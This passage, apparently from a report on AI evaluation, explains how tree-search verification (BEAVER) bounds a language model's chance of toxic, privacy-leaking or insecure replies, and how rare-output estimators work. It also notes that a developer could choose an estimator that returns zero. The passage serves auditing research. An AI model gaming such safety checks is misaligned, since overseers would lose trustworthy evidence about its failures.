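A language model's replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Nazeri and colleagues obtain lower bounds by counting only the harmful replies they find in this tree. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also searches the tree for harmless replies, which gives an upper bound.

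Their program always extends the most probable unfinished reply. Each extension takes one forward pass, a single evaluation of the model that gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, the program applies the rule and adds the reply's probability to the good or the bad total. The remaining probability could belong to good or bad replies, so the chance of a bad reply lies between the bad total and the bad total plus the remainder.

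Suppose the finished replies include good ones with total probability 0.7 and bad ones with total probability 0.1. The chance of a bad reply is then between 10 and 30 percent, because the remaining 0.2 could be all good or all bad. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order takes fewer forward passes to deal with every reply or partial reply more probable than a given tolerance.

#### How tight the bounds are

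Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: leaking e-mail addresses, writing insecure code and continuing a text in a toxic way. Replies had at most 16 tokens in the first task and 32 in the others. The 300 prompts for each task combined ordinary requests with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour.

On the toxicity task, the average lower and upper bounds were roughly 22 to 39 percentage points apart, depending on the model. The average chance of a toxic reply was between 9 and 32 percent for Qwen3-4B and between 76 and 98 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

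A prompt counted as safe if its bounds proved that the model follows the rule at least 90 percent of the time, and as risky if they proved that it does not. Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts and risky on 54, and the rest were undecided. Llama-3.3-70B was safe on one and risky on 279. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 took less than 25 minutes.

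If a verifier samples 51 replies to one prompt and sees no violation, the Clopper–Pearson formula puts the failure rate below the same 10 percent threshold with 99 percent confidence. At 32 tokens per reply, this takes about 1,600 forward passes. BEAVER needed about 450 to 600 per toxicity prompt on four of the five models, and its verdicts are certain relative to the chosen rule.

Wadhwa and colleagues also drew their prompts at random from a larger collection, so they can bound the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95 percent confidence, each of the five models is risky on at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts. The method counts undecided prompts as not risky, so this result again supports the accuser. A developer could instead count the prompts proved safe, meaning those with a failure rate of at most 10 percent. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, that count is 142 of 300,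 which would show that at least about 41 percent of the prompts in the collection are safe.

#### Why the tree favours the accuser

When a rule forbids certain content, the accuser can stop at a partial reply that already breaks it and add the whole branch to the bad total. The developer has to follow every clean branch to its end, because a partial reply that is still clean may break the rule at the next token.

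This becomes impossible for long replies. If no token is ever more than 90 percent likely, a 500-token reply has probability at most 2^−76, the figure from the previous section, so the developer would have to complete at least 2^75 replies to account for half of the total probability. To prove a failure rate of at most 2^−30, it would have to account for all but about a billionth of it.

BEAVER's shortcuts also widen the bounds. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of about 99 percent, and counts the rest as unresolved. Over 32 tokens, this alone can leave more than a quarter of the probability unresolved. The bounds remain valid, but a developer who wanted to prove that the failure rate is tiny would have to leave out much less.

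Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are even harder to check. Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and bound only the probability of a bad final answer. In one test on two such models, they examined chains of reasoning containing code that passed the rule. For 22 percent of these chains in one model and 49 percent in the other, the program proved that the final answer would be insecure more than 10 percent of the time. The bound for each sampled chain is certain, but the sample gives only statistical evidence about the other chains.

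The method also requires access to the probability of every next token, so outsiders can use it on models with published weights but not on those available only through an ordinary interface. Its results apply to one version of the weights and one way of sampling. But a verifier with the weights can recompute the bounds without trusting the developer.

### Estimates of rare outputs

Other research tries to estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the rare event to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several such methods on eight kinds of text, and none gave the smallest error on all eight. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies how likely a random prompt is to make a particular token the model's most probable output. The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, with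 only one, two or four layers.

Importance sampling looks for prompts that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Another method records the model's internal activations, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts, so a thousand recorded activations give a million artificial ones. The method treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate rare probabilities when they are not.

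The 2026 paper proposes splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of 2^−30, for example, is the product of thirty probabilities of 1/2. At each step, the program keeps the activations that come closest to triggering the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly, so that it always starts from activations that passed the previous step. In the ideal case, the estimate is right on average. In practice, the program varies the copies using a fitted model of the activations, so any error in that model carries over to the estimate.

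Which method is best depends on how one scores the errors. The new method did better than its strongest competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could be best, because it tended to overestimate.

An estimate that is usually too high is more useful to a cautious regulator than one that is usually too low, but neither is a certificate. Researchers measure the accuracy of these methods by comparing their estimates with true probabilities obtained some other way, and nobody has the true probabilities for a large model's failures. A developer who can choose the estimator can pick one that returns zero. To tell whether bad outputs are rare or the search failed, a verifier would need the billions of runs that the estimator was meant to avoid.
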